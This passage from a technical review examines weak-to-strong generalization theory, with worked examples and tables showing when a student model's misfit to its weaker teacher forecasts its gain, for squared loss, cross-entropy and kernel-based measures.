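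The O(·) notation hides constants that the theorem doesn't specify, so a developer can't compute the bound as a number.

The √ε term appears because the features can't quite express the truth. Here ε is the strong ceiling's error, which the true-label scores in the previous section estimate. More weak labels don't reduce this term. The term with C accounts for the student's limited sample, where C measures how rich the set of heads is. Halving this term takes 16 times as many weak labels. The last term allows for an unlucky draw of examples, and it grows as the developer asks for more certainty.

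A small ceiling error ε can matter a great deal because the bound depends on its square root. To account for imperfect features, the proof subtracts 2ε + 2√(εF) + 2√(εA) from the misfit, where F is the weak error and A is the squared distance between the student (given unlimited weak labels) and the best head. If ε is 0.01, F is 0.25 and A is 0.04, the total is 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.16, so the theorem guarantees a gain only if the misfit exceeds 0.16.

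In this bound, having few weak labels only weakens the guarantee. But *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that in linear regression, a shortage of labels can itself produce a gain. The paper's teacher and student use the same set of functions and the same training rule, without regularization, so with unlimited weak labels the student could copy its teacher and would gain nothing. The student beats the teacher exactly when the number of weak labels falls in an intermediate range, because fewer labels give it too little signal and more labels lead it to reproduce the teacher's noise.

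### One misfit, two outcomes

A small example shows how much depends on realizability. Suppose there are two directions, and the student can express only the first. The teacher outputs (1.5, 1). The closest point the student can reach is (1.5, 0), so the misfit is 1. What this does to the error depends on the truth:

| Truth | Weak error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
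| (2, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 | −1 |

In the top row, the task is realizable. The teacher's second coordinate is pure error, and the student improves by dropping it. In the bottom row, the teacher's second coordinate is exactly right, and the student loses it because its features can't express it. All three rows have the same inputs, teacher outputs, student features and trained student, which is everything observable without true labels. Misfit alone therefore doesn't show whether the gain is positive or negative, or even whether there is any gain.

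For unrestricted linear heads, Li and Cai give the exact relation:

gain = misfit − 2⟨f, g − s⟩

The difference g − s is the part of the teacher's output that the student didn't learn. The correction is twice the overlap between g − s and the truth, which in the table is twice the truth's second coordinate. Li and Cai also have their own pair of indistinguishable situations, with gains of −1 and +3. They prove that any rule for guessing the gain's sign without true labels is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two.

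If we know that the ceiling's error (the error of the best head) is at most ε, Li and Cai's results imply that the gain lies between M − 2√(εM) and M + 2√(εM), where M is the misfit. This is the narrowest interval possible without more information about the truth. The whole interval is above zero when M is more than 4ε. For example, with a misfit of 1 and an ε of 0.04, the gain is between 0.6 and 1.4. In the bottom row of the table, ε is 1, so the interval runs from −1 to 3, and the actual gain is at the lower end.

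The true-label probe can't forecast the gain on its own, but combined with the misfit it can determine whether the gain is positive or negative. If the probe's error is low and the student still disagrees strongly with its teacher, the disagreement probably comes from the teacher's errors. If the probe does badly, a large misfit is uninformative.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) give a guarantee that doesn't assume the task is realizable or the set of heads is convex. For squared loss, they show that the average gain is at least the average misfit minus a residual, where the averages are over the randomness in how both models are trained. The residual is twice the product of the student's root-mean-square error and its root-mean-square distance from an average teacher. That teacher is the average of all the teachers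 that could have led to the same student, weighted by how likely each was.

In the earlier example, suppose the truth is (2, 1) and the teacher is equally likely to output (1.5, 1) or (1.5, −1). The student learns (1.5, 0) either way, which is also the average teacher output, so the residual is zero. The teacher's error is 0.25 in the first case and 4.25 in the second, for an average of 2.25, while the student's error is always 1.25. The average gain is therefore 1, the same as the misfit, even though the task isn't realizable.

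That is reassuring for someone who trains many teachers, but less so for a developer with just one, which could be the teacher with the 0.25 error. If only one teacher could have led to the student, Xu and colleagues' bound reduces to the triangle inequality and guarantees no gain. They acknowledge that one generally can't compute the average teacher in practice, but they prove, for one ridge regression example, that the residual vanishes as the student grows while the misfit stays positive. Charikar and colleagues' theorem includes no such explanation of why a larger student should help.

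The original theorem can also fail for ridge regression. Li and Cai give a one-dimensional case in which the truth is 1 and the student's penalty halves whatever label it receives. A perfect teacher outputs 1 and the student learns 0.5. The misfit is 0.25, but error rises from 0 for the teacher to 0.25 for the student. This happens even though the features can express the truth, because the penalized student isn't the closest available point to the teacher. A fixed cap on the size of the weights would be safer than a penalty. The capped heads still form a convex set, so the theorem applies as long as the head that expresses the truth is within the cap.

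### Experiments with frozen features

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on synthetic tasks. A randomly initialized five-layer network turned each input into 16 features, and a random linear function of those features gave the true label. The teacher was a two-layer network and the student an eight-layer one. They pretrained both on ten such tasks, with 2,000 examples per task, and then froze their features. For each of 100 new tasks, they trained the teacher's linear head on 2,000 true labels and the student's on 2,000 of the teacher's outputs. They then measured the teacher's error, the student's error and the misfit on fresh inputs.

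A second version of the experiment used a student with exactly the right features, which makes the task realizable. A third created both models by adding random noise to the true network's weights, with five times as much noise for the teacher as for the student. In all three versions, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. The theorem guarantees only that the gain is at least as large as the misfit, but equality would be expected with linear heads.

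The match between misfit and gain is less impressive if the student is nearly perfect. Such a student is about as far from the teacher as the truth is, so the misfit, the weak error and the gain are all about the same. If the weak error is 1 and the student's error is 0.01, the gain is 0.99, and simple geometry keeps the misfit between 0.81 and 1.21 whatever the features are. A student that still makes substantial errors is a harder test.

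In the most informative synthetic experiment, Charikar and colleagues reversed the roles, using the eight-layer network as the teacher and the two-layer one as the student. They also swapped the two noisy networks. The plots mirrored the earlier ones, with the student's accuracy falling by about as much as the misfit. The same happens in the two-direction example if the teacher outputs the truth, (2, 1), and the student can learn only (2, 0). The misfit is 1 and the gain is −1.

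Always choosing the larger model as the student isn't enough to avoid this. In another run, the two-layer network again taught the eight-layer network, but they had only five pretraining tasks with 250 examples each. The results resembled those with the roles reversed. Charikar and colleagues attribute this to the simpler network learning better features when pretraining data is scarce. They conclude that feature quality should decide which model counts as strong. That is sensible, but judging feature quality for a particular task usually requires true labels.

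They also ran the experiment on real data, again training only linear heads. For molecules, the student was MolBERT, a 12-layer transformer pretrained for 100 epochs on chemical data. The teachers were two-layer transformers of various widths, pretrained for two epochs. The tasks were to predict a molecule's solubility in water (the ESOL dataset), the energy released or absorbed when it dissolves (FreeSolv), and how readily it dissolves in fats (Lipop).

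There were also two language tasks. In the first, the models scored essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12 on six qualities, such as grammar and cohesion. The student was the 110-million-parameter version of BERT, and the teachers were smaller BERT models. In the second, the models rated French reviews of public services from 0 to 4. The student was a 335-million-parameter French model, and the teachers were eight other French models.

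Charikar and colleagues report that misfit accurately characterized the gain on the molecular tasks and that the language tasks largely followed the same trend. On a synthetic task, they made the set of heads non-convex by adding a nonlinear function after the linear head, and the relation still held for all three functions they tried. But their figures for choosing among teachers on the molecular tasks show a looser relation than their summary suggests.

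### Choosing a teacher by its bound

Suppose a developer has several teachers and wants the one that will produce the best student. The theorem suggests subtracting each student's misfit from its teacher's error and picking the teacher with the smallest result. Charikar and colleagues tried this on the molecular tasks. The table gives the bound (weak error minus misfit) and the student's true error for each teacher, averaged over three ways of splitting the data.

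| Teacher's width | Lipop: bound | Lipop: true error | ESOL: bound | ESOL: true error | FreeSolv: bound | FreeSolv: true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 | −0.888 | 1.391 | 1.090 | 4.783 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 | −0.245 | 1.523 | 2.906 | 3.840 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 | −0.363 | 1.457 | 3.004 | 4.521 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 | −0.302 | 1.658 | −0.159 | 4.997 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 | 0.490 | 1.634 | 6.495 | 6.586 |
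| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 | 0.258 | 1.879 | 4.856 | 7.364 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 | 0.008 | 3.440 | 2.976 | 9.510 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 | 0.262 | 3.420 | 6.759 | 10.447 |

The rule picks the best teacher on Lipop and ESOL. On FreeSolv it picks the teacher of width 32, whose student has an error of 4.997. The teacher of width 64 would have given a student with an error of 3.840, and two other teachers would also have been better choices.

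The bounds themselves do worse than the choices. The student's true error is higher than the bound in all 24 cases, so the misfit always overstates the gain. The excess is between 0.04 and 0.17 on Lipop and between 1.1 and 3.4 on ESOL, where it is more than the student's entire error for half of the teachers. Five of the bounds are negative, so they cannot be valid upper limits on a squared error. Charikar and colleagues take the negative values as a sign that the error terms in their second theorem are not negligible. A developer can likewise conclude that at least one of the theorem's conditions has failed if the misfit exceeds the weak error.

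The teachers' predictions probably contain some correct information that the student's features can't express, which would make misfit overstate the gain, as in the bottom row of the two-direction example. Overfitting is another likely cause, because the student's head has 768 weights to fit and FreeSolv has only about 640 molecules and ESOL about 1,100, compared with 4,200 for Lipop.

Overfitting makes the bound move in the wrong direction. In the earlier realizable case, the truth is (2, 0) and the bound equals the student's error of 0.25. If a small training sample shifts the student by 0.6 along the first axis, with equal chance in either direction, its error becomes 0.01 or 1.21, an average of 0.61. Its misfit rises to 1.36 in both cases, so the bound falls to −0.11 and the student looks better by the rule, even though its average error has risen.

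Choosing the widest teacher works about as well as choosing by the bound. The two rules make the same choice on Lipop and ESOL, and the widest teacher is slightly better on FreeSolv (4.783 instead of 4.997). Across all eight teachers, the rank correlation between the bound and the student's true error is 0.93 on Lipop, 0.64 on ESOL and 0.57 on FreeSolv. For the teacher's width, counting a wider teacher as better, the correlations are 0.76, 0.93 and 0.93. These differences are imprecise because there are only eight teachers and the bounds varied a lot between splits on FreeSolv. But the experiment doesn't show that misfit adds much to knowing which teacher is widest, and finding the width requires no labels or training.

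Misfit alone doesn't show which teacher will produce the better student, even when the task is realizable. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two teachers have the same misfit of 1, and each student gains 1. One student has an error of 3.25 and the other 7.25, because the second teacher had a larger error to begin with. Reversing the sign of the true function swaps the two students' errors but changes nothing that a developer could observe in unlabeled data. To choose between the teachers, the developer therefore needs to know their errors, and measuring those requires true labels.

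If the task isn't realizable, even knowing the weak errors may not be enough. Li and Cai construct two teachers, each fitted to the truth by least squares on its own features. Both teachers have an error of 5 and lead to a misfit of about 0.83, so both bounds are 4.17. But one student has an error of 4.83 and the other 7.5, and again these errors can be swapped without changing the unlabeled data. The strong ceiling's error is the same in both situations, so knowing it doesn't help to choose between the students.

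Charikar and colleagues also suggest looking for teachers with a large misfit, and combining several teachers in the hope of a gain close to the sum of their misfits. For linear students on a realizable task, simple averaging can't achieve that sum, because the gain over the averaged teacher equals the misfit with the averaged labels, which is never larger than the largest single misfit. A large misfit is not worth seeking for its own sake, because adding an error that the student can't learn raises both the misfit and the gain without changing the student.

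### Computing misfit before fine-tuning

A developer can use misfit as a forecast by first fitting a linear student, which takes little compute, and using its misfit to help decide whether to fine-tune the whole model. If F is the table of frozen features and g is the list of weak labels, the least-squares weights are (FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀg, provided the inverse exists. Only g changes from one teacher to the next, so comparing eight teachers takes one pass of the strong model over the inputs, one set of labels from each teacher and eight small calculations.

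The developer should measure misfit on inputs that weren't used to fit the head. A linear head with more weights than examples can usually match its training labels exactly, which would make the misfit zero however the student behaves on other inputs. Fresh inputs avoid this problem and need no true labels, although the overfitting described above can still inflate the measured misfit.

A developer who has true labels can measure the linear student's gain directly, as in the previous section, without assuming realizability. The bound is mainly useful when the developer has only unlabeled data and someone else has already measured the teacher's error on the same kind of inputs. It then needs no new labels, but it depends on the features being good enough.

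A few true labels may be enough to determine the sign of a linear student's gain. In Li and Cai's formula, only the overlap ⟨f, g − s⟩ is unknown, and the developer can estimate it by averaging the product of each true label and the difference between the teacher's and student's outputs. The number of labels needed depends on the noise and the size of the gain, but not directly on how many features the student has. It grows with the inverse square of the gain, so a gain half as large needs about four times as many labels.

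The theorem does not show whether a linear student's misfit forecasts the gain from full fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the features and the student no longer comes from the convex set in the theorem. Charikar and colleagues kept the features frozen in every experiment, so each misfit they report comes from the same student whose gain they measured. They also covered only numerical predictions with squared loss, whereas most weak-to-strong experiments use classification. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the result to classification in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*.

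## Does the misfit result hold for classification and richer models?

A language model trained for classification outputs a probability for each option, and training usually minimizes cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeled option. Charikar and colleagues' theorem for squared loss doesn't cover this case.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju proved a version of the misfit result for cross-entropy. To use it, a developer has to train the student with a different loss from the usual one and average the outputs of many heads. In their experiments on real data, students with a larger misfit had a lower loss, but their gain was smaller than the misfit.

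### Measuring the distance between probabilities

Their proof replaces squared distance with a more general measure, the Bregman divergence. It starts from a convex function φ, one whose graph curves upward. Draw the tangent to the graph at b. The divergence between a and b is the height of the graph above that tangent at a:

D(a, b) = φ(a) − φ(b) − φ′(b)(a − b)

This is zero when a equals b and positive otherwise. If φ(a) = a², it works out to (a − b)², the squared distance. If φ(a) = a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a), it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities:

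KL(a‖b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

A model's cross-entropy against the truth is KL(truth‖model) plus a term that depends only on the truth, so the gain is the same under either measure of error.

Unlike squared distance, KL depends on the order of its arguments. Suppose a teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and its student gives it 0.9. Then reverse KL, KL(student‖teacher), is 0.226, while forward KL, KL(teacher‖student), is 0.311. Ordinary cross-entropy training on weak labels minimizes forward KL.

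### The inequality for classification

Let f, g and s again stand for the truth, the teacher's outputs and the student's outputs, now all probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and average each divergence over inputs. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's result for KL is:

KL(f‖s) ≤ KL(f‖g) − KL(s‖g)

The truth is the first argument of the KL divergence in both error terms, and the student is the first argument in the misfit. As with squared loss, the student's possible outputs must form a convex set that contains the truth. The student must also have the lowest reverse KL to the teacher of any member of that set.

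The reason is similar too. For any truth, teacher and student,

gain = KL(s‖g) + ⟨f − s, ℓ(s) − ℓ(g)⟩

where ℓ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) is the log odds and ⟨ , ⟩ is the average product over inputs. The last term is also the rate at which reverse KL changes as the student starts to move from s toward f. Convexity allows that move, and s already has the lowest reverse KL, so the rate can't be negative.

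Suppose that on one question the student's features allow only probabilities from 0.9 to 0.99. The teacher outputs 0.6, so the student learns 0.9 whichever order of KL it minimizes. The outcome depends on the truth:

| True probability | Teacher's error | Student's error | Reverse misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.333 | 0.017 | 0.226 | 0.316 |
| 0.90 | 0.226 | 0 | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| 0.75 | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.226 | −0.042 |

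In the first two rows, which are realizable, the gain is at least the reverse misfit. In the second row, the forward misfit of 0.311 would overstate the gain by more than a third. In the third row, the truth lies outside the student's range, and the student does worse than its teacher.

### What ordinary training guarantees

Developers usually train a single logistic head, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and they use forward KL. If the task is realizable and weak labels are unlimited, this also produces an exact relation:

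KL(g‖f) − KL(s‖f) = KL(g‖s)

The gain equals the misfit, but the arguments of every divergence are in the opposite order from before. The error here is KL(s‖f), which isn't what developers normally measure. It is also infinite when the truth is a definite yes or no and the student is not completely certain.

A student can satisfy this relation and still have a higher cross-entropy than its teacher. Suppose the student has one feature, equal to 1 on half the inputs and 2 on the other half, and its head multiplies the feature by a weight to get the log odds. The true log odds are 3 and 6, which correspond to probabilities of 0.953 and 0.998. The teacher is exactly right on the first half but outputs 0.8 on the second. Ordinary training on the teacher's outputs gives the student probabilities of 0.751 and 0.901. If error is the KL divergence with the prediction first and the truth second, the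 student's error is 0.097 lower than the teacher's, which equals the misfit. In the usual order, with the truth first, the student's error is 0.120 and the teacher's is 0.105, because the student's error exceeds the teacher's on the first half by more than it falls below it on the second.

This affects how to interpret the synthetic experiments by Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used a related KL measure for regression and found that gain was close to misfit for both reverse and forward training. But for forward training they measured error in the reversed order, so the result doesn't show that forward misfit predicts the usual gain.

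### Averaging many heads

Logistic heads don't form a convex set. For example, with one feature x, we can average the probabilities from a head whose log odds are 5x and a head that always outputs 0.5. This average approaches 0.75 as x grows. No single logistic head can produce it, because every head with a positive weight on x approaches 1.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train k heads together with k positive mixing weights that sum to 1, and the student outputs the weighted average of the heads' probabilities. A limited number of heads is enough because, when k heads are drawn at random from any average of many heads, some draw has an average close to the original. The gain is then at least the misfit minus an error term of order 1/√k, or √(c/k) for c classes, so halving the error term takes four times as many heads.

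The error term has a large constant. Let ρ be the average over inputs of the largest value of 1/p that any head can produce, where p is the probability it gives to a class. With c classes and k heads, the main part of the error is ρ^(3/2)√(c/4k). If the heads' probabilities can go as low as 0.1 on every input, ρ is 10, and with two classes and 100 heads the main part is 2.2. Always giving each class 50% yields a cross-entropy of only 0.69, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful at this k. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that the result held much more tightly in their experiments than the theorem suggests.

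The theorem also covers averages of k fully trained networks, provided the networks can express the truth, avoid probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and reach nearly the lowest possible loss. A developer can't verify the last condition for a large network, and training 100 copies would take far more compute than the run the forecast was meant to inform. Even when only the heads are trained, reverse KL makes the optimization non-convex, whereas ordinary training of one logistic head is convex.

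### Tests on real data

Mulgund and Pabbaraju first repeated Charikar and colleagues' synthetic experiment as a classification task, with 2 to 100 classes and students that took the average of 100 heads. Gain and misfit were nearly equal, with more scatter at 100 classes.

They then used four language datasets: BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon Polarity. They trained the teacher, a linear probe on GPT-2's features, on half of each dataset and used it to label the other half. Each student averaged 100 heads on frozen features from one of three larger GPT-2 models, and they trained it from 10 random starts. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher. On all four datasets, larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss, and on three, accuracy never fell as size increased. On two image datasets, with AlexNet as the teacher and the two DINO models as students, the student with the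 larger misfit had a lower loss and a higher accuracy.

These results support using misfit to rank students. However, the larger GPT-2 model always had the larger misfit, so a developer could have gotten the same ranking on the language tasks from parameter counts.

The size of the gain was harder to predict. Misfit was consistently larger than the gain, although under the theorem the gain should be at least as large as the misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute this largely to a failure of the realizability assumption, since even students trained on true labels had a substantial test loss. When they graded teacher and student against the strong ceiling model's predictions instead of the true labels, gain and misfit agreed more closely. This supports their explanation, but misfit then measures how much closer the student has come to the ceiling model's answers, including the wrong ones,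 rather than how much closer it has come to the truth.

They also tried 1, 10, 50 and 100 heads. More heads brought misfit and gain closer together on every dataset except ImageNet, though the improvement slowed. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so √(c/k) is still above 3 with 100 heads.

### The cost of switching to reverse KL

To get the misfit guarantee, a developer has to replace the usual loss with reverse KL, so it matters whether reverse KL produces worse students. Reverse KL penalizes a student less than forward KL does when the student is more confident than its teacher. In the earlier example, with the student at 0.9 and the teacher at 0.6, the penalty is 0.226 under reverse KL and 0.311 under forward KL. The two penalties swap if the teacher is at 0.9 and the student at 0.6.

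Yao, Yang and colleagues independently proved the reverse-KL inequality in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) and compared forward and reverse losses. GPT-2 models of four sizes learned to pick the preferred reply from 4,000 weakly labeled pairs, on one dataset about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. Reverse KL gave a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12 combinations of teacher, student and dataset. Reverse cross-entropy, which is reverse KL plus the student's entropy, matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of the 12.

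The advantage was less consistent when Xu and colleagues fine-tuned whole GPT-2 and Qwen models on the same two datasets. Reverse cross-entropy was better for all six model pairs on helpfulness but for only one of six on harmlessness. With Qwen-1.8B teaching Qwen-14B, it raised accuracy by 1.4 points on helpfulness and lowered it by 1.1 points on harmlessness. Loss functions that combined both orders of cross-entropy had the best accuracy, or tied for it, in all 12 cases.

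The switch therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all, and may improve it. But comparing training losses doesn't test whether misfit forecasts the gain. Reverse KL also requires the weak labels to be probabilities. If a human supervisor answers only yes or no, the label is 1 or 0, and reverse KL is infinite unless the student is equally certain of the same answer.

Yao and colleagues also improved the theorem for limited data. The error from a finite sample now shrinks with the square root of the number of weak labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels rather than 16 times as many. Their bound still includes the error term for imperfect features.

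### Without convexity or realizability

Without these assumptions, misfit limits how much the error can change but doesn't determine whether it rises or falls. In their paper on capabilities and limitations, Yao and colleagues prove that the student's cross-entropy differs from its teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of the misfit. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends this two-sided limit to f-divergences, another family of measures that includes KL, so choosing a different loss from that family doesn't determine the direction either.

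For squared loss, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) shows that the student's error is at most (√weak error + √misfit)². The same argument gives a lower limit of (√weak error − √misfit)². If the weak error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error lies between 0.09 and 0.49, so the gain is between −0.24 and 0.16. Under Charikar and colleagues' assumptions, the gain is at least 0.04.

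Language models can end up at the wrong end of such a range. Yao and colleagues trained students for more epochs to make them imitate their teachers more closely, and the students' accuracy fell toward the teachers'. GPT-2-XL eventually dropped below the 90.95% accuracy of its teacher, GPT-2-Base. GPT-2-XL had the capacity to fit the weak labels closely, and its remaining misfit did not indicate improvement.

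Xu and colleagues' guarantee on the average gain, which needs neither assumption, also has a version for KL. In that version, the residual depends on how close the student's log odds are to the average log odds of the teachers that could have produced that student. Xu and colleagues approximated this average by fine-tuning copies of one weak model on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions. On Amazon Polarity, students of the combined teacher had a lower test loss than students of single teachers.

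Misfit can also shrink as the student grows, as in Xu and colleagues' ridge regression example, whereas it rose with student size in Mulgund and Pabbaraju's language experiments.

High misfit may also partly reflect confident mistakes by the strong model. Osooli and colleagues split misfit into the average difference between the two models' scores, the spread of each model's scores, and how closely the scores vary together. They then trained models on human-preference data in four ways and looked for cases where the strong model was confidently wrong and the weak model was unsure. Of the quantities they studied, the spread of the strong model's scores was most strongly associated with these errors. A wider spread also raises misfit when the other parts are held fixed.

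### What a developer could forecast

Even an accurate forecast of cross-entropy may not predict PGR, which is usually calculated from accuracy. Suppose the correct answer to two questions is yes. The teacher gives "yes" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.01, and the student gives 0.49 and 0.40. The student's average cross-entropy is 0.81, much lower than the teacher's 2.64, but the teacher gets one question right and the student gets neither. In the earlier table, both models answer yes in every row, so accuracy doesn't change even where the gain is 0.316.

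As with squared loss, a developer needs separate evidence that the strong ceiling's error is small. Even then, misfit is only a rough guide to the size of the gain in cross-entropy. There is more support for using misfit to rank several students of the same teacher on the same task, although only for heads on frozen features.

A developer could make such a ranking before fine-tuning by training an average of heads on each candidate's features with reverse KL, then measuring the misfit on fresh inputs. The candidates should include models of similar size but different pretraining. Parameter counts can't rank those models, so the test would show whether misfit adds information beyond model size.

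## Can the two models' representations forecast the result without labels?

Xue and colleagues derived a measure that needs neither true labels, unlike probe accuracy and evidence scores, nor a trained student, unlike misfit. A developer runs the two pretrained models on the same unlabeled inputs, builds a kernel from each model's features, and uses the kernels to calculate how much the student could learn that the teacher could not. The calculation doesn't use the weak labels either, so the developer can do it before training the teacher.

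Xue and colleagues found that teachers that scored better on the measure generally produced more accurate students, even when the whole student was fine-tuned. But each of their experiments compared teachers for a single student, and they did not check whether the measure predicts the student's error better than the teacher's accuracy does.

### Principal representations

The theory covers linear heads fitted to frozen features by ridge regression. It splits each model's features into principal representations and a remainder. The principal representations are the directions along which the features' variances and correlations with the labels, as measured on the training sample, are close to what unlimited data would give. The remainder must be either very small or similar to noise, meaning that each example's remainder is almost unrelated to any other's.

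For instance, a model's features might have ten strong directions, which are the principal ones, and an enormous number of much weaker ones. During training, a linear head can use the weak directions to memorize individual examples. These directions have almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs, because the new inputs' components along them are unrelated to those of the training examples.

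A noise-like remainder adds about the same amount to every diagonal entry of the kernel and almost nothing to the other entries. The ridge penalty does the same, so the remainder acts as an extra penalty. Let K_w and K_s be the kernels of the teacher's and student's principal representations on the student's n training inputs. Then:

P_w = (K_w/n)(K_w/n + (β_w + γ_w)I)⁻¹

P_s = (K_s/n)(K_s/n + (β_s + γ_s)I)⁻¹

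Here β is the ridge penalty and γ is the extra penalty from the remainder. P_w and P_s have the same form as the smoothing matrix S used earlier for ridge regression. If y is the list of true labels, P_w y is the part that the teacher can reproduce from its principal representations. When the penalties are negligible, P_w and P_s are exact projections, which keep everything within a model's principal directions and drop the rest.

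### From the teacher's error to the student's

The teacher learns from true labels on a separate set of examples. On the student's inputs, it then outputs approximately P_w y and misses (I − P_w)y. The student trains on the teacher's outputs, while the strong ceiling model trains on y. As in the earlier split of a ridge student's error, the two trained models differ only by the part of the teacher's error that the student keeps. On new inputs, that is the part that the student's principal representations can express. Xue and colleagues therefore prove that

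prediction gap ≈ (1/n)‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖²

where the prediction gap is the average squared difference between the student's and the ceiling model's predictions on new inputs. The approximation becomes exact as the samples grow. In effect, the theorem works out the teacher's errors from its features and the true labels, so nobody has to observe them.

The forecast works only if the teacher is wrong because its features can't express the answer. A teacher trained on too few examples can make errors even when its features are adequate, and the theorem's conditions exclude such errors. In *W2S*, a set of lecture slides, Lei puts the theory in the class where the student has knowledge the teacher lacks. In the other class, the student gains by using knowledge more efficiently during fine-tuning.

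A small prediction gap means that the student comes close to its ceiling, but that ceiling may be poor. If regularization is weak and the features have no extremely weak directions, the student's error is roughly the prediction gap plus the ceiling's error. Without these conditions, the student's error is only known to be at most (√gap + √ceiling error)². For example, with a gap of 0.09 and a ceiling error of 0.04, the student's error is about 0.13 if the conditions hold and could be as high as 0.25 if they don't.

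### Removing the labels

The formula still contains y. To remove it, Xue and colleagues replaced the actual labels with the worst possible ones. The operator norm of a matrix, written ‖ ‖op, is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Leaving out an error that vanishes with sample size, this gives:

prediction gap ≤ C‖P_s(I − P_w)‖²op

C is the average squared label, which is 1 if the labels are +1 and −1. It is the same for every teacher on a given dataset, so a developer comparing teachers can ignore it. The label-free measure is the norm ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖op. It lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better.

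This step can lose a lot of precision. Suppose the student has two principal directions, the teacher has only the first, and the penalties are negligible. The measure is then 1, its worst value, regardless of the labels. The actual gap is 0.01, a hundredth of the bound, if 99% of the labels' power lies along the first direction, and 1 if the labels lie entirely along the second.

The measure also does not depend on which task the labels are for. If a developer wants the same essays scored for grammar and for cohesion, the inputs are identical, so the measure has the same value for both tasks with the same settings. But the teacher may be much better at judging grammar. Li and Cai's result shows that no label-free score can always avoid this kind of mistake.

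With exact projections, the measure also can't rank teachers that have fewer principal directions than the student. If the student has 50 and a teacher has 40, some combination of the student's directions lies entirely outside the teacher's, so the measure takes its maximum value of 1. In practice, the penalty in P_s prevents this by shrinking the student's weaker directions. If P_s shrinks a direction to 0.3 of its length, a teacher that misses only that direction gets a value of 0.3. How well the measure separates teachers therefore depends on the penalties, which the developer has to choose.

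Xue and colleagues also derived a bound based on ‖P_s(I − P_w)P_s‖op, which is tighter when the ceiling's error is small. If P_w is an exact projection, this norm is the square of ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖op, so both rank teachers identically. The two also performed similarly in the experiments, where P_w included a penalty.

### Fitting the teacher's errors without repeating them

The theorem helps explain benign overfitting, in which a student fits the weak labels almost perfectly and still beats its teacher. Xue and colleagues illustrate it with an artificial task in which the true label y has a normal distribution with variance 1. The student's first feature is y itself. The teacher's first feature is √η y + √(1 − η) ζ, where ζ is independent noise with variance 1 and η is the share of the feature's variance that comes from y. Both models also have a huge number of weak features that contain only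 noise.

When η = 0.6, the teacher's best prediction is its first feature multiplied by √0.6, which is 0.6y + 0.49ζ. Its error is −0.4y + 0.49ζ. The mean squared error is 0.40, with 0.16 from the first term and 0.24 from the second.

The student trains on the teacher's outputs. Its first feature can reproduce the 0.6y but not the 0.49ζ. The student fits the 0.49ζ with its weak noise features, which let it memorize each training example separately, so its training error is almost zero. On a new input the noise features take unrelated values, so what the student memorized contributes almost nothing. The student then outputs about 0.6y, and its error is 0.4² = 0.16.

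So the student repeats only the part of the teacher's error that its principal feature can express. Its gain and its misfit on new inputs are both 0.24, as one would expect from Charikar and colleagues' theorem, although its misfit on the training examples is close to zero.

If the task were only to predict the sign of y, PGR would be close to 1 in accuracy, compared with 0.6 in squared error. With large enough samples, the student's output of 0.6y nearly always has the right sign, while the teacher's output does about 78% of the time.

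The same result holds more generally when the ceiling model is nearly perfect, the student's remainder is noise-like enough for the student to memorize any labels, and (1/n)‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² is below the teacher's error. In this example, the number of features must grow faster than the square of the number of training examples. For 10,000 examples, the square is 100 million, far more than the several thousand features in a typical final layer.

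### A teacher that is barely better than guessing

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, analyzed a more extreme case, in which the teacher's accuracy approaches 50% as the number of samples grows, yet the student's approaches 100%. The student's features can express everything the teacher's can, so the student could have copied the teacher's mistakes.

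The teacher trains on n true labels and then labels m = nᵘ new examples, where u is greater than 1. Each model has many independent, normally distributed features, a few of which have higher variance than the rest. The true label is the sign of one of these high-variance features. The teacher has a subset of the student's features, and the gap in variance between its high-variance features and the rest is smaller. Both models use the linear classifier with the smallest weights that fits every training label exactly.

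The student's accuracy is 1/2 + arctan(R)/π, where R is the ratio of true signal to noise in its output. A ratio of 0.1 gives 53% accuracy, a ratio of 1 gives 75% and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. The weak labels contain very little signal, but the student's features emphasize the direction that contains it. With enough weak labels, the signal outweighs the teacher's mistakes.

How many labels are enough depends on the features. Let a model have nᵖ features, of which nʳ are favored, and let the favored features hold a share n⁻ᵠ of the total variance. Writing p, q and r for the student and q_w and r_w for the teacher, Wu and Sahai prove that the student succeeds if

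u > q_w + r_w − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

and ends up guessing if u is below this threshold. The theorem has further conditions, including an upper limit on u.

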